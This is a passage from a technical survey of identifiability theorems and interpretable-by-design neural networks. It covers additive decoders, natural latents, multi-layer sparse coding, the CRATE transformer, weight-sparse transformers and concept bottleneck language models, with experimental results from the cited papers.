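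To see how u can rule out the rotation, suppose u is the time of day when the picture was taken, either morning or evening. In the morning the ball's height has variance 4 and its brightness has variance 1, and in the evening the variances are swapped. Height and brightness are still independent at each time of day. But w₁ and w₂ now have a covariance of 1.5 in the morning and −1.5 in the evening, so they can't be the factors in a model whose factors must be independent for every value of u.

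Khemakhem and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. It assumes that:

1. The input is x = f(z) + ε, where the noise ε is independent of the factors. (A technical condition on the noise holds for Gaussian noise, among others.)
2. Different factors always give different values of f(z).
3. For each value of u, the factors are independent, and each has a density proportional to Qᵢ(zᵢ) · exp[Tᵢ₁(zᵢ)λᵢ₁(u) + … + Tᵢₖ(zᵢ)λᵢₖ(u)]. Bell curves have this form, with zᵢ and zᵢ² as the functions T. The λs depend on the mean and variance.
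4. There are nk + 1 values of u that change the λs in sufficiently different ways. Precisely, if we subtract the list of all nk λs at one of these values from the lists at the others, the resulting nk vectors are linearly independent.

Any model of the same form that fits the data perfectly then satisfies

T(z) = A·T̂(ẑ) + c,

where T(z) lists all the functions Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ), T̂ does the same for the learned factors, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant. Under some further conditions, A does no more than reorder the factors and rescale each one separately, so each learned factor corresponds to exactly one true factor.

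With five factors whose means and variances both change, the fourth assumption requires at least 11 values of u. If the factors follow bell curves and only their means change, even a thousand values are not enough to separate them, because the rotated variables w₁ and w₂ are still independent for every value of u, just with different means.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five factors and 40 time segments of 1,000 points each. The learned factors had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true ones, while three similar methods that did not use u failed. Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed in the published paper that the theorem covers discrete observations, but later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim.

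On real data, we can count the values of u, but we can't check the third assumption directly because it concerns factors that nobody observes. Suppose we want to recover people's height and weight, and u is their age. Height and weight are correlated at every age, so the assumption fails. A model with independent factors might still fit the data well, but its factors might be something like overall size and build instead of height and weight. A bad fit would be evidence against the assumptions, but a good fit shows only that some independent factors could have produced the data.

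Another problem is that these theorems hold in the limit of infinite data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that they give no guidance on how many samples are enough. Khemakhem and colleagues show how this can matter for an earlier method, which trains a network to recognise the time segment an observation comes from. When a single observed number was enough to recognise the segment, the network recognised it accurately without separating the factors.

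### A mixing function that adds up

Lachapelle and colleagues take the other route and restrict the mixing function. They divide the factors into blocks, such as the two coordinates of each ball in a picture, and assume that the picture is a sum with one term per block:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_K(z_K),

where each z_k is now a whole block. A picture of a red ball and a blue ball on a black background has this form, because it is the sum of a picture of the red ball and a picture of the blue one. The additive models described earlier have the same form, but there the inputs to the curves are known.

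Additivity rules out most ways of scrambling the factors. Suppose a network describes the heights z₁ and z₂ of the two balls by their sum a and their difference b. The red ball's height is then (a + b)/2, so a pixel halfway up the picture should turn red only when (a + b)/2 is close to one half. An additive decoder can only add a number that depends on a alone to a number that depends on b alone, and no such sum can produce this pixel.

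The theorem has five assumptions:

1. Each picture corresponds to exactly one z, and both f and its inverse are smooth.
2. The true and the learned decoder are both additive, with the same sizes of block, and each of their terms gives different pictures for different values of its block.
3. The true f is *sufficiently nonlinear*, meaning that at every z in the training data the first and second derivatives of all the terms f_k are linearly independent.
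4. The values of z in the training data form a connected region.
5. The network reconstructs the training data perfectly.

Each learned block is then a reversible function of exactly one true block. The factors may depend on each other, and no extra variable is needed.

The third assumption excludes linear mixing functions, because a sum of linear functions stays additive however we recombine the factors. Two balls with two coordinates each give ten derivatives, so the picture must have at least ten pixel values. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288. The fourth assumption prevents the blocks from swapping roles. If the training pictures fell into two unconnected groups, the first learned block could describe the red ball in one group and the blue ball in the other. In the experiments, recovery was worse when the region was not connected.

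We can check some of these assumptions by looking at the pictures. When one object partly hides another, the picture isn't the sum of two separate ones, so a single overlap violates additivity, and most photographs contain overlaps. Two identical objects violate the first assumption, because swapping them leaves the picture unchanged. Nonlinearity is harder to check because it depends on the derivatives of the unknown f. Lachapelle and colleagues could calculate these derivatives for their balls only because they had the program that drew the pictures.

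Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, prove a similar result under the condition that each pixel responds to at most one object at a time. Smooth enough functions of this kind are always additive, so overlapping objects are a problem here too. (The next section covers another restriction, in which each input uses only a few out of many possible components.)

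### Combinations that never occurred in training

An additive decoder can also be correct for pictures unlike any in the training data. Suppose each ball can be low or high, and no training picture shows both balls high. For any additive function,

f(high, high) = f(high, low) + f(low, high) − f(low, low).

All three pictures on the right occur in training. The true and learned decoders agree on them, and both are additive, so they must also agree on the missing fourth picture. A non-additive decoder could reproduce all three perfectly and still output anything for the fourth.

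In the general version, every value of each block must occur somewhere in training, but not every combination has to. The guarantee does not cover a ball higher than any in the training pictures. The training data must also combine the values with some variety. If both balls were always at the same height, the data would not determine f₁ and f₂ separately, just as inputs that are always equal leave the curves of an additive model undetermined. The new combination must also be possible in the world, since the decoder will draw even impossible ones, such as two solid balls in the same place.

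Lachapelle and colleagues tested this by leaving out all pictures with both balls in the upper half. The table shows how well the learned blocks match the true ones, scored out of 100 and averaged over ten training runs.

| Pictures | Unrestricted decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Balls move vertically, familiar combinations | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| The same networks, both balls high | 73.7 | 89.5 |
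| Balls move in both directions, independently | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Balls move in both directions, positions related | 78.1 | 99.9 |

The additive decoder could generate the missing pictures, but the unrestricted one couldn't. Both reconstructed the familiar pictures with very small errors, so the reconstruction error didn't show that the unrestricted decoder had mixed up the factors.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow objects to overlap, but they assume much more knowledge. Their network receives the true factors and only has to learn to draw the picture. They write the mixing function as

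f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),

where φ_k draws object k by itself and C combines the drawings, for example by placing one in front of another. The designer has to know C. Every value of each object's factors must again occur in training, and the training pictures must also show enough of each object. When one object can hide another, each pixel of the hidden object has to be visible in at least one training picture in which that object looks the same. In general, the condition is that a certain matrix, a sum of the derivatives of C over such pictures, has full rank.

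They tested the theorem on pictures of two simple shapes. A score of 1 means the network draws every picture perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always drawing the average picture.

| Training pictures | Network | Familiar combinations | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | ordinary | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Random combinations | built around C | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| One shape stays fixed while the other varies | ordinary | 0.95 | −0.50 |
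| One shape stays fixed while the other varies | built around C | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| The two shapes are always similar | built around C | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The ordinary network did worse than the average picture on the third row, although it had seen every value of every factor and did well on familiar combinations. The rank condition is a serious obstacle for real data, because it is difficult to show that the data-generating process meets it. For this reason, *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) connects its method to this theorem but gives no guarantee.

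### Reading an unfamiliar picture

A decoder that draws new combinations correctly is not yet enough for interpretability. We also want the encoder to read the factors from a new picture, and perfect reconstruction of the training pictures doesn't ensure this. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, use the decoder to produce extra training material for the encoder. They work with *object-centric* networks, which describe each object by its own block of numbers, or *slot*:

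1. The encoder turns two training pictures into slots.
2. For each slot, the procedure picks the version from one of the two pictures at random.
3. The decoder draws the resulting combination.
4. The encoder reads the new picture, and training penalises any difference from the slots that went into it.

They prove that a network with an additive decoder recovers the objects in all combinations if it reconstructs the training pictures perfectly and this penalty is zero. They also assume that each pixel depends on at most one object at a time, in both the true and the learned decoder, and that the factor values in training form a convex region.

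To test which parts matter in practice, an experiment changed Slot Attention, a popular object-centric model, one step at a time. The training pictures showed two objects that never overlapped. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Version | Objects recovered, familiar combinations | Objects recovered, new combinations | Reconstruction, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Slot Attention | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
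| With an additive decoder | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Also with the penalty | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Also with slots that always start from the same values | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

An additive decoder made little difference until the encoder was also trained on new combinations, as the theory predicts. The standard decoder isn't additive because it compares all the slots to decide which object each pixel belongs to. This comparison is useful when objects overlap, so getting the guarantee means giving up a feature needed for real scenes. Random recombination could also produce a picture with two backgrounds when scenes are realistic. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore don't claim to have a method for real photographs.

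Later experiments suggest that object-centric networks are useful even without a guarantee. In *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) found that these networks can handle new combinations of a single object's properties, while earlier models designed to separate individual factors did very poorly. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) tests how well a network can use different image encoders to answer questions about unfamiliar combinations of properties in three kinds of computer-generated scene. Object-centric encoders did better in the harder tests and needed fewer images. Ordinary encoders did better only in the easier tests, and typically needed much more computation afterwards.

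The theorems do not cover these results because they require every possible state of each object to occur in training. They apply to a red square next to a blue triangle if both objects appeared in training, but not to a red triangle if none did.

### Variables that two models must share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a variable in one model must also be present, in some form, in another model of the same world. They assume nothing about a mixing function. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each explain two observations X₁ and X₂ by hidden variables of their own, and they agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe. Two conditions on a hidden variable Λ are important:

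- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, the observations are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Suppose Alice's variable mediates. Wentworth and Lorell prove that it is a function of every mediating variable Bob could have if and only if it is also redundant.

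Suppose somebody draws two cards from a pack that is either all red or all blue, and each card has an unrelated random number on it. Alice's variable is the colour. It mediates, because the colour is all the cards have in common, and it is redundant, because each card shows it. Bob's variable is the colour together with the number on the first card, which also mediates. We can translate Bob's variable into Alice's by ignoring the number, but we can't translate in the other direction. Bob's variable isn't redundant, because the second card doesn't show the first card's number.

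Given Bob's variable, the two cards are independent, but we can still read Alice's colour from either one. Two independent readings are certain to agree only if neither is uncertain, so Bob's variable must determine the colour. Conversely, suppose Alice's variable is a function of every variable that mediates. The whole first card mediates, and so does the whole second card, so Alice's variable is a function of each card alone, which means it is redundant.

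The theorems still hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met. Suppose Carol flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. The bias mediates between the batches. The majority side in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias is uncertain about that majority by at most about 0.12 bits. The majority is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. If 900 flips in one batch come up heads, we expect about 900 in the other, which we wouldn't know from the majority alone.

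Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable part of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant parts are nearly independent. Two physicists with different theories of the gas should therefore each have a variable that determines its temperature.

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The heights of fathers and sons are correlated, but nothing we can determine exactly from each man's height on its own accounts for the correlation.

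These conditions are easier to test than the earlier ones because a redundant variable can, by definition, be calculated from the observations. We can try to predict it from each observation separately, then check whether the observations are still related once we know it. The second check is difficult with images, since two images could be related in many ways. The theorem also has conditions on Bob. If Alice is a person and Bob is a neural network, the network's variables must mediate, and the person and the network must make the same predictions about these observations.

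Wentworth and Lorell note that children learn words from a few examples and that different neural networks seem to develop similar internal structure. These observations suggest that concepts often converge, but they don't measure mediation or redundancy. Even when a translation exists, somebody still has to find it. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth adds that natural latents identify which information has to pass between parts of a system, but give much less information about how a model should represent it or what laws connect the variables. A commenter objects that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, so an AI system wouldn't necessarily share them.

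### A test with known factors

Nobody knows the true factors behind most real data, so researchers usually test these methods on data generated to fit their own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a physical experiment instead. A light source shines through two rotating polarisers, filters that dim the light depending on the angle between them, and a camera takes a picture at the other end. The five factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. The researchers set all five, so they know the true values.

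They tested three methods that use different kinds of extra information. They also ran each method on a noise-free simulation of the experiment to see whether the real measurements caused any failure.

The first method compares 60,000 pictures taken under different conditions. The researchers shifted one factor in each condition. The average correlation between the learned and true factors was 0.89 in the simulation but 0.29 in the real experiment. The method's theory assumes that the factors determine the picture exactly, but the real pictures contain noise. This noise depends on the polarisers and isn't added to the picture, so the first assumption of Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem would fail here too.

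The second method looks for factors that two sets of measurements have in common. It recovered the three colours from the camera and a set of light sensors, even though these sensors violate one of its assumptions. It failed to recover the polariser angles from the camera and the angle sensors, although this task seems easier because each sensor measures its angle almost directly. The pictures contain information about the angles, since a network with the same architecture could learn to predict them when trained on labelled examples.

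The third method tracks factors over time and takes as input which one the researchers changed at each step. It failed in both the experiment and the simulation. Its learned factors scored 0.09 and 0.12 for predicting the true factors they were supposed to match, where 1 is perfect.

Only the first failure can be traced to a broken assumption about the mixing function. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the other two methods probably suffered from a combination of broken assumptions and poor training, and they can't rule out that different architectures or more data would have helped. An identifiability theorem describes only models that fit perfectly, so its guarantee doesn't apply when training fails to find one. The test also can't check assumptions about how the factors influence each other, because the researchers chose those influences themselves.

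The same apparatus would be difficult for additive decoders, because the polarisers multiply the light by a factor instead of adding to it. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that taking logarithms turns products into sums, which could separate the lights from the polarisers. But this factor is roughly the squared cosine of the difference between the two polarisers' angles, and its logarithm does not split into one term for each polariser.

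## Layers derived from an assumed model of the data

The identifiability theorems state which factors a perfectly fitted network must recover, but they don't specify how to design the encoder. A designer who assumes a more specific model of how the data arise can write an algorithm that undoes this process and make each step a layer, so the weights have a meaning from the start. If the assumed model is true, theorems about the algorithm also apply to the network.

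### Sparse codes

The best-studied account is *sparse coding*, which assumes that every signal is a weighted sum of a few items from a fixed list. The list is the *dictionary* D, and its items are *atoms*. In symbols,

x = Dγ,

where the *code* γ has one entry per atom, giving the weight of that atom in the signal x. Most entries are zero. For a small patch of an image, the atoms might be short edges at various angles, and a patch that shows a corner would need only two of them.

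Dictionaries usually have more atoms than the signal has pixels, so many codes produce the same signal. Whether only one *sparse* code does depends on how similar the atoms are. If every atom has length 1, the *mutual coherence* μ is the largest overlap between two different atoms, meaning the largest absolute value of their inner product. It is 0 if all atoms are at right angles and 1 if two of them are identical or exact opposites. A classical theorem, on which Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, build their own results, states that a code is the sparsest possible, and the only one that sparse, if it has fewer than

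½(1 + 1/μ)

non-zero entries. With μ = 0.1 the limit is 5.5, so five entries are allowed.

To see why, suppose two codes, each with at most five non-zero entries, produced the same signal. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most ten atoms that equals zero. Let w be the largest absolute weight. The other atoms, at most nine, have to cancel the atom with that weight, but each contributes at most 0.1w in its direction, for a total of at most 0.9w. So w must be zero and the codes are the same. With six entries each, eleven other atoms could contribute up to 1.1w, and the argument fails.

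### A layer that looks for the code

The simplest way to look for the code is to compute the signal's inner product with every atom, subtract a threshold β and replace negative results with zero. As a formula, this is

ReLU(Dᵀx − β),

which is an ordinary network layer with the atoms as its weights and −β as its bias. Codes with negative entries fit too, if the dictionary also contains each atom with its sign reversed.

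Suppose there are three atoms, each pair of which has an inner product of 0.1, and the signal is the sum of the first two. The signal's inner products with the three atoms are 1.1, 1.1 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.6, the layer returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it finds the right atoms but gives each half its true weight.

It can also find the wrong atoms. Suppose a signal combines the first two atoms with weights 1 and 0.1, and the inner product of those atoms is −0.1. The signal's inner product with the second atom is then 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, while its inner product with a third atom, which it doesn't contain, is 0.11. No threshold keeps the second atom and drops the third, although the code has only two entries, well within the limit of five.

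The layer therefore needs a stricter condition. Let m and M be the smallest and largest non-zero entries, ignoring signs, and k their number. An atom in the signal has an inner product of at least m − (k − 1)μM with it, and an atom outside the signal has at most kμM. A threshold can separate the two groups if

k < ½(1 + m/(μM)).

With μ = 0.1, this allows five entries if they are all the same size, two if the smallest is half the largest, and none if it is a tenth. Noise of size ε lowers the limit by a further ε/(μM).

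Papyan and colleagues also analyse a more careful algorithm, *basis pursuit*, which looks for the code whose entries have the smallest total size. One way to carry it out is to repeat the step

γ ← S(γ + Dᵀ(x − Dγ)/c),

where S shrinks each entry towards zero and c controls the step size. The term x − Dγ is the part of the signal that the current code fails to explain. Starting from γ = 0 with c = 1, the first step is the same as the ordinary layer. On signals without noise, basis pursuit recovers the code exactly under the original condition, however unequal the entries are.

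### Codes of codes

To get a deep network, Papyan and colleagues assume that the code is itself a signal with a sparse code of its own:

x = D₁γ₁, γ₁ = D₂γ₂, and so on.

*Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling* (Sulam, Papyan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a handwritten 6. The first dictionary contains small edges, the second combines a few of them into longer strokes, and the third combines strokes into a digit. Estimating the codes one after another with the simple layer is the same computation as the forward pass of a convolutional network.

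In these dictionaries, every small atom can appear at any position in the image. A limit of five entries for a whole photograph would be useless, so the theorems count only the entries that can affect one patch. If the code at every layer has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) non-zero entries per patch, where μ is the value for that layer, then the whole set of codes is unique. The proof works layer by layer, since the signal determines γ₁ and γ₁ determines γ₂.

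If the stricter condition holds at every layer, with the error from the previous layer counted as noise, the forward pass finds the right atoms at every layer and approximately the right weights. Papyan and colleagues prove this for a two-sided version of the ReLU, which also lets large negative values through. They point out that their theorem goes beyond ordinary stability, because it also shows that the output is close to the codes that generated the signal.

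The guaranteed accuracy gets worse with depth. For layered basis pursuit with noise, each layer multiplies the error bound by 7.5 times the square root of the number of non-zero entries in a patch. With four entries per patch this factor is 15, so after three layers the bound is 3,375 times the original noise. Sulam and colleagues avoid this growth by finding the deepest code first and multiplying it by the dictionaries to get the others. The bound for their best possible solution doesn't grow with depth.

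### How well images fit the model

Papyan and colleagues tested their theorems on one-dimensional signals they had built to satisfy the conditions. In the deeper layers, μ was about 0.0043, which allows up to 115 non-zero entries, and the codes had at most seven. The forward pass always found the right atoms in signals that met its condition. When they made the entries too unequal for that condition to hold, the forward pass failed but layered basis pursuit still worked.

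It is not obvious that any natural signal satisfies the multi-layer model. Sulam and colleagues show that with random dictionaries, the model describes only the zero signal. Multiplying a sparse code by a random dictionary almost certainly gives a result with no zeros, but that result is the next code, which the model requires to be sparse. All dictionaries after the first must therefore consist mostly of zeros.

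Sulam and colleagues learned such dictionaries from handwritten digits. The second dictionary was 99% zeros and the third 99.8%, and about 15 nonzero entries in the deepest code were enough to approximate a digit. For a code with 15 nonzero entries to be provably unique, no two of the 1,024 digit-sized atoms could overlap by more than about 0.034. This condition is hard to meet when atoms resemble digits or parts of digits, because two slightly different versions of a stroke overlap heavily. Sulam and colleagues point out that coherence is a worst-case measure and a poor guide to practical performance. This is reasonable, but it also means that good results on digits are not evidence that the theorem applies to them.

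Digits are also much simpler than photographs, and even for digits the match was approximate. *Reframing Neural Networks* (2021) states that the multi-layer guarantees assume that training has found parameters for which sparse codes exist on the dataset, and that coherence is low at every layer. None of the experiments described here shows that both conditions hold for natural photographs.

Part of the condition is easy to check for each input. Anyone with the weights can calculate μ, and anyone who finds an exact code can count its nonzero entries. If there are few enough, the theorem proves that no other code is as sparse. But this check can't show that the world produced the signal from these atoms. The theorem assumes that the network's weights are the true dictionaries, whereas ordinary training chooses weights that predict labels well. Even the true code guarantees a correct class only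 if the code determines the class and the final classifier has learned the mapping from code to class.

### A transformer derived from an objective

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), by Yu, Ma and colleagues, applies the same method to transformers. Their network, CRATE, cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, or *token*. The assumption is that tokens can be arranged to lie near a few low-dimensional subspaces, which are flat sets such as lines and planes through the origin. For example, if each token in a plane lies on one of two lines, we need two coordinates to describe a token, but only one if we know which line it is on.

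The objective turns this saving into a number. For a set of tokens Z, the network should make

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

as large as possible. R estimates how many bits it takes to store the tokens to a fixed precision without using the subspaces, and Rᶜ how many it takes with them. The last term counts non-zero entries, and λ sets its weight. A high value means that the tokens as a whole are spread out, that each group is compact, and that each token uses few coordinates.

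Each layer then takes two steps to improve the objective:

1. Compression lowers Rᶜ. The layer projects all tokens onto each subspace, measures how similar they are there, and moves each token towards those it resembles. This has the form of attention, with one attention head per subspace. A standard head uses three separate matrices to compare and combine tokens, while here the matrix that describes the subspace does all three jobs.
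2. Sparsification is one step of the repeated update from the section on sparse codes, with a learned dictionary. It takes the place of the feed-forward block that follows attention in a standard transformer.

The derivation is only partly rigorous. Computing the exact slope of Rᶜ requires inverting a large matrix. To get attention, Yu and colleagues replace the inverse with a simple approximation and then apply softmax, which turns similarities into weights that add up to 1. The sparsification step also assumes that changing to the new dictionary leaves R roughly the same. The objective therefore motivates the architecture, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that every layer improves the objective.

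Researchers can measure whether each layer improves the objective it was derived from. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook that derives CRATE this way, reports that in trained networks each layer consistently lowers both the compression and sparsity measures. Being able to test this is an advantage over a standard transformer, whose layers have no stated purpose to test them against. The result is weaker evidence for the assumption about the data. The book separates the forward pass, which improves the objective for given subspaces and dictionaries, from training, which learns those subspaces and dictionaries from examples. If training adjusts them to predict labels, they need not match any subspaces that the data had beforehand.

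The original paper reports strong accuracy on ImageNet, but Yu and colleagues did not try to match the best transformers, which have had years of engineering. They made the most basic choice at every step of CRATE's design and expect other choices to improve the network. The longer version, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction: Compression Is All There Is?* (2023), also claims that CRATE's internal representations have much clearer meanings than those of standard transformers. That claim rests on inspecting trained networks. The derivation does not make a subspace correspond to anything a person would recognise, and no theorem about CRATE guarantees a correct classification.

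### Writing the variation of objects into layers

Sparse coding and CRATE assume something about the statistics of data. Satkiewicz (2024), in *Towards White Box Deep Learning*, starts from the observation that an object can look many ways but looks only one way at a time. His *semantic feature* consists of a learned pattern f, a set P of parameters, and a rule L that uses each parameter to produce a slightly altered version of f. The feature's response to an input d is that of its best-matching version:

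response = max over p in P of match(d, L(p)(f)).

The altered versions of a stroke in a digit might be slightly shifted, tilted or stretched. The designer chooses the rule L, and during training the network can learn both the pattern and which alterations to include.

Satkiewicz built a network of four such layers to tell handwritten 3s from 5s:

1. The first sorts pixel values into off, undecided and on. After training, the boundaries were at 0.365 and 0.556.
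2. The second checks whether each pixel lies on a bright line, by comparing its surroundings with a small pattern in 32 rotations.
3. The third compares the image with eight larger shapes, each in 32 learned positions and distortions.
4. The fourth answers "3" if one of the first four shapes matches well and the other four don't, and "5" in the opposite case.

He attacked the network by changing each pixel by up to 0.3, without having trained it on such attacks. A larger version with an ordinary linear layer at the end handled all ten digits.

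| Task | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 5 | about 5,000 | 99.5% | 92% |
| All ten digits | about 20,000 | 98% | 80% |

Most of this robustness comes from the first layer, which by Satkiewicz's account raised accuracy under attack from 0% to about 86%. An attack can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, which still counts as off, and lower a white one from 1 to no less than 0.7, which still counts as on, so only grey pixels can cross a boundary and change category. The condition on the world is therefore that most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, which is true of scanned handwriting but not of photographs. Training with random noise also added about 62 percentage points.

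The larger shapes made the network easy to understand but not robust, and attacks easily fooled it when Satkiewicz applied that layer directly to the image. He could see from the mismatched shapes what had gone wrong, and he designed the first two layers to fix it. This shows how a readable structure can help a designer even without a theorem.

Satkiewicz does not prove that the network is robust, and a stronger attack might lower the figures. He cites about 94% as the best certified result for all ten digits against changes of this size, so networks with a guarantee do better than his, which measured 80%. The approach also requires someone to define the permitted alterations for each kind of data. He calls his first results on CIFAR-10 promising but says they show how carefully the rule L must be designed, and he admits that the network's transparency may be difficult to achieve on harder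 data.

### Which properties of the world help

Ordinary networks learn to classify photographs although nobody builds a dictionary or a list of distortions into them, which suggests that the world has properties that suit them. Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argued in *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?* (2016) that several of these properties come from physics: its formulas usually multiply only a few quantities together, things mostly affect their neighbours (locality), and the same laws hold everywhere (symmetry).

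Each property reduces how much there is to learn. A table with one entry for every black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels would need 2⁷⁸⁴ entries. A formula that only multiplies pixels in pairs needs 306,936 coefficients, one for each pair. If only horizontal and vertical neighbours interact, it needs 1,512. If the rule is also the same across the whole image, it needs two, one for each direction.

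Lin and colleagues also explain why depth helps. With smooth units, a network with one hidden layer needs 2ⁿ units to multiply n numbers to any desired accuracy. A deep network can multiply them in pairs, using four units per multiplication. Multiplying 20 numbers this way takes 76 units instead of about a million. These theorems are about formulas, so applying them to labels such as "cat" requires a further assumption.

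Toy languages allow more exact predictions, because researchers make up the rules themselves. In the *random hierarchy model*, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues introduced in 2023, a class expands into a short string of symbols, each symbol expands into another string, and so on for L levels. Every symbol has m interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. The network sees only the bottom level and has to name the class. The prediction is that a deep network needs about

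(number of classes) × mᴸ

training examples. With eight classes, four synonyms, four levels and expansions into pairs, each input has 16 symbols and there are about 8.6 billion possible inputs, but about 2,000 examples should be enough.

This happens because, within any given class, each synonym occurs as often as the others. Once there are enough examples to distinguish this pattern from chance, the network can treat synonyms as the same symbol, which removes one level of the problem. This requires small parts of the input to carry some information about the class. If the label depends on whether the number of symbols of a certain kind is odd, and all combinations are equally likely, no small part carries such information, so the network cannot learn the rule this way, even though the rule is simple.

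A network can succeed without having learned the structure that produced the data. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that patterns in data shape the structure inside networks. They cite small language models that learned which words follow each other before they learned to match nested brackets. But they worry that AI systems trained on examples of good behaviour may learn a simple, wrong rule instead of the intended one.

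They illustrate this with a result about Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible settings of a network by how well they explain the data. For large n, it favours the solution with the lowest value of

n·ℓ + λ·log n,

where n is the number of examples, ℓ the average error per example and λ a measure of the solution's complexity. Suppose a simple solution has ℓ = 0.51 and λ = 5, and a more accurate one has ℓ = 0.50 and λ = 10. With 1,000 examples the simple one wins, by 545 to 569. With 10,000 the accurate one wins, by 5,092 to 5,146. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference and may settle on either, although Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report that the theory has been a useful guide to how structure develops in real networks.

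## Imposing structure on language models

Most of the guarantees so far concern networks that choose from a short list of classes. A language model instead assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and writes by repeatedly choosing one. Researchers have imposed structure on these models mainly by removing most of the network's connections or by splitting its predictions into named concepts. Both methods make some statements about the model true by construction, but neither comes with a proof that what the model writes is correct.

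### Removing most of the connections

In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is non-zero, so each neuron affects many others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models that OpenAI trained so that most of their weights are zero. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps every weight at first, then gradually fewer, until about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

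The models learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that still achieved a loss of 0.15 when they fixed every other component at its average value. That loss corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well overall.

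The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string. Together, these parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to inspect them all.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. From this structure, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. It did, although the original test examples had not shown this error. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

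The evidence for these circuits is still experimental. The model continues to perform well when everything outside the circuit is fixed at its average value, but its performance collapses when only the circuit is fixed this way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is an imperfect test of whether a circuit describes what the model does. For closing strings, a proof of correctness should be possible in principle without any condition on the world, because the rules of Python determine the right answer, just as arithmetic does for Max-of-K. But the proof would have to cover every program up to some length and account for the whole network's influence on the circuit.

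Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, for both training and use. Making a model of fixed size sparser makes it more readable but worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think training methods and software can be improved, but they expect sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones.

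They therefore also tried training a sparse model as a readable counterpart to an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate between the two at every layer. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse model's internal state and translated that change to the dense model, it became much more likely to output the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many non-zero weights in sparse models have an explanation, far more than in dense models. It also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. By that count, a model in which 99.9% of the weights are zero would be at least 99.9% interpretable even if none of its non-zero weights had been explained, so only the share of non-zero weights with an explanation is informative.

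### Splitting predictions into named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds concept bottlenecks to language models for both classifying and generating text. In classification, these models matched ordinary ones and sometimes did better. However, the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with concept bottlenecks often lose accuracy because their lists of concepts may be incomplete.

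The company Guide Labs deals with this by letting information outside the list through separately. Its Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, has eight billion parameters and writes by filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64. Just before the output, the model splits its internal state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

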